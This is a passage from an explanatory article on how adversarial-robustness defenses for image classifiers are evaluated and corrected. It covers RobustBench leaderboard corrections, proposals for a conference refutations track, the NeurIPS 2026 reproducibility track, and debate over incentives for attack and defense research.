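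Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds, unless they come with a proof, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and intend to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test. For now, the exclusions cover many of the defenses whose robustness is disputed. Stochastic activation pruning, DiffPure and *Ensemble everything everywhere* all use randomness, so RobustBench lists neither the original claims nor the lower results.

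For the models it accepts, RobustBench handles corrections better than any conference does. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit the result through a separate form. The leaderboard then shows two figures for the model, the AutoAttack result and the lowest result from any valid test, with a note naming the attack. RobustBench calls the two kinds of test complementary and ranks models by the lowest result.

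Doubtful entries also get a flag. AutoAttack issues a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run, which is a sign of gradient masking. The rule came from the case of *k*-winners-take-all, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the RobustBench team ran Square Attack with thirty restarts.

### The leaderboard in 2026

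In early April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255 had 98 defended models and one undefended model, up from 63 entries in the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper. The best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. No entry came from a paper dated after 2024, possibly because of fewer submissions or slower updates, so a newer defense's absence from the list is not evidence for or against it.

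For 16 of the 98 defended models, another evaluation found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did. In 12 of these cases, the defenders' own, more thorough evaluation produced the lower figure, and the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points. The other four corrections were between 2 and 11 points. One was for *k*-winners-take-all, and three were for models built by adding a component to a robust model already on the list. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100 had a fourth correction to a model built this way.

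| Dataset and added component | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on the top model | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on another model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise robust accuracy by one to two points in each case, which put it first on both leaderboards. When an evaluator attacked it with substitute gradients (BPDA), the gain disappeared and the modified models scored slightly lower than the original models. The neural ODE block replaces part of a network with a differential equation. Adding adversarial examples made on the original model to the AutoAttack test removed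 the block's apparent gain of almost five points. Anyone who adds a component to a robust model could run this check before publishing.

Of these models, RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for *k*-winners-take-all and the neural ODE model, which had the two largest corrections, but not for any of the MeanSparse models. It lists reliability as "Unknown" for another 31 of the defended CIFAR-10 models, most of them older. One of those 31 cannot have a large correction, because its robust accuracy is proved to be at least 32.24% and AutoAttack measured 32.64%.

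RobustBench also keeps results for different models separate. Its ranking uses 7.40% for *k*-winners-take-all, and a note gives Tramèr and colleagues' 0.16%, explaining that they attacked a different network. But the leaderboard has no column for the result claimed in the defense's own paper, which RobustML did collect, so readers can't see that this model's developers had reported 52.4%.

### Citations after a correction

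Some later papers omit corrections even when a well-known leaderboard lists them. *VanillaBench*, the 2026 collection of results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy. That is MeanSparse's result under AutoAttack, and the leaderboard's corrected figure is 73.10%. Using one standard test for every model is reasonable in a comparison, and the corrections lower the average across all 98 models by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but they change which model ranks first.

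In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a critique of a prominent paper on why adversarial examples exist. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the critique has 2% as many citations as the original. This is a single pair of papers, and neither proposes a defense that later failed. Many authors who cited the original may also have had no reason to discuss the point in dispute.

Their other example is Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. Its paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of the paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but for years readers had to piece this together from scattered online comments.

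Neither figure measures how often researchers cite a broken defense as if it worked. Citation totals can't measure it because many authors cite a broken defense to say that it failed. Someone would have to read the sentence containing each citation and sort the papers by whether their authors could have known about the break. The later work on diffusion purification, which treats DiffPure's original figure in different ways, would be a useful test of this method.

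### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing standards, probably starting with a pilot. They model it on the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference set up because its ordinary review criteria suited that work badly and gave researchers too little reason to do it.

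Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim, tries to improve the record and changes what the field believes. They should reject complaints about minor details or about who deserves credit. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, as journals do with errata. This link may be the most useful part of the plan for disputes over defenses, because the attack papers already exist but most readers of the original papers don't find them.

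They chose the name because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. The 2018 test of adversarial logit pairing is an example from research on defenses, since its ten-step attack would give much the same high accuracy each time someone repeated it. They also quote Carlini's complaint that the developers of InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, called it private without defining the term, so no attack could count as breaking it.

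Reviewers would check that the criticised paper's authors knew about the objections and had a proper chance to answer them, and the authors could respond formally during the review. Anonymous review may be impossible because the evidence can include public exchanges between the two sides.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections:

- **Important critiques already get published.** Conferences have accepted some and even given them awards, as ICML did with the obfuscated gradients study. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques are harder to get through review, because many reviewers don't care about the earlier paper and a few have ties to it.
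- **The track could attract petty or hostile submissions.** They expect the review criteria and the right of reply to limit this.
- **A refutation can itself be wrong.** They cite the 2024 evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, and recommend strict review with several rounds of exchange between the two sides.

Their account of that last example contains a small error. They write that the evaluators found the mistakes in their own experiments, but Fort, the defense's first author, found the bug. The correct version is a better argument for their plan because the criticised author checked the evaluators' code most carefully.

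The evidence for the proposal is mostly anecdotal, as its authors acknowledge. They lead with five disputes, and in three of these at least one of the proposal's authors had written the critique. They therefore know first-hand how hard critiques are to publish, but they also have an interest in the disputes they describe.

### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has since adopted something narrower, making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference on an experimental basis, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments, and some university courses built their teaching around it. The NeurIPS announcement, *MLRC 2026*, describes the track as the first dedicated venue for such work inside a major machine-learning conference.

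A paper must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews submissions year-round. The challenge's committee then checks whether the paper suits the track. NeurIPS scheduled the accepted papers for presentation in Sydney between 6 and 13 December 2026.

| | Proposed refutations track | NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Challenge or correct influential claims | Test published claims, whatever the outcome |
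| Papers open to study | Influential machine-learning publications | Papers from top venues, 2025 onwards |
| Review | By the conference, under special criteria | By TMLR, then a brief check for fit |
| Criticised authors | May respond during review | No role specified in the call |
| Link from the original paper | Yes | Not mentioned in the call |
| Place of publication | The conference | TMLR, not the NeurIPS proceedings |

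The date limit excludes most disputed defenses, including all those from 2018 and 2020, but newer ones may still benefit. The organisers welcome failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations, and accept studies that extend a claim to new settings, which could include a stronger attack. They also recommend depositing code in an archive that gives each version a permanent identifier, which would have helped in the dispute over Sabre.

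BlackboxNLP, a workshop on language processing, is also running a 2026 challenge in which participants check the robustness of recently published results, for instance by comparing them with trivial baselines.

### Who gains from breaking, defending and correcting

Youqian Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks too much. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 AI security surveys into 644 attacks and 518 defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys that allowed a comparison, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

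These totals depend heavily on which surveys are included. The first 16 list 787 attacks and 563 defenses, or 1.4 attacks per defense, if a work counts once for each survey that cites it. Leaving out one survey of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, and leaving out one survey of certified robustness raises it to 1.9. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect what survey authors chose to cite, not the field's whole output.

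Among the cited works, security venues published about two attacks for every defense, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each published more defenses than attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, all from those three conferences.

More attack papers don't necessarily mean more re-evaluations, because an attack paper doesn't have to test anyone's defense. It can present a new kind of attack on an unprotected model, which is easier to publish as a discovery. Zhang's imbalance is therefore consistent with the 2019 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that only about one paper re-evaluates defenses for every ten that propose one.

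Zhang also objects that a defense has to hold against every attacker and keep the model useful, while an attack only has to succeed against one model under favourable conditions. But for robust accuracy, this difference follows from the definition. Defenders who find the standard too strict can make a narrower claim, as TAR's developers did in 2025.

One counterargument to Zhang's position is that researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. Zhang replies that this no longer applies in mature areas such as adversarial examples, where another attack may be worth less than a better defense. Re-evaluations partly support the counterargument, since tests published in 2024 still found accuracies tens of points below those claimed in that area. Without such tests, a reward for defenses would also go to ones that don't work.

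The other counterargument is that good defenses exist but are hard to turn into working products. Some companies may also keep theirs secret, so a count of published papers would miss them. Zhang accepts that this is true in some areas but answers that secret defenses don't add to shared knowledge of what works. The paper leaves open which incentives would help.

Correcting the record brings researchers less credit than publishing a new attack or defense. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new method for training networks had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. The researcher said that the community wouldn't value a paper about it, and left the finding on Twitter. When NeurIPS announced its reproducibility track, it similarly said that reproducibility studies do badly when reviewers look for novelty, because they propose no new method and set no record.

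Authors have even less reason to correct their own papers. In 2020, the ML Retrospectives workshops at ICML and NeurIPS invited them to do so and also accepted papers on conflicting claims in related work. That same year, Dhillon and Carlini published their joint erratum on stochastic activation pruning.
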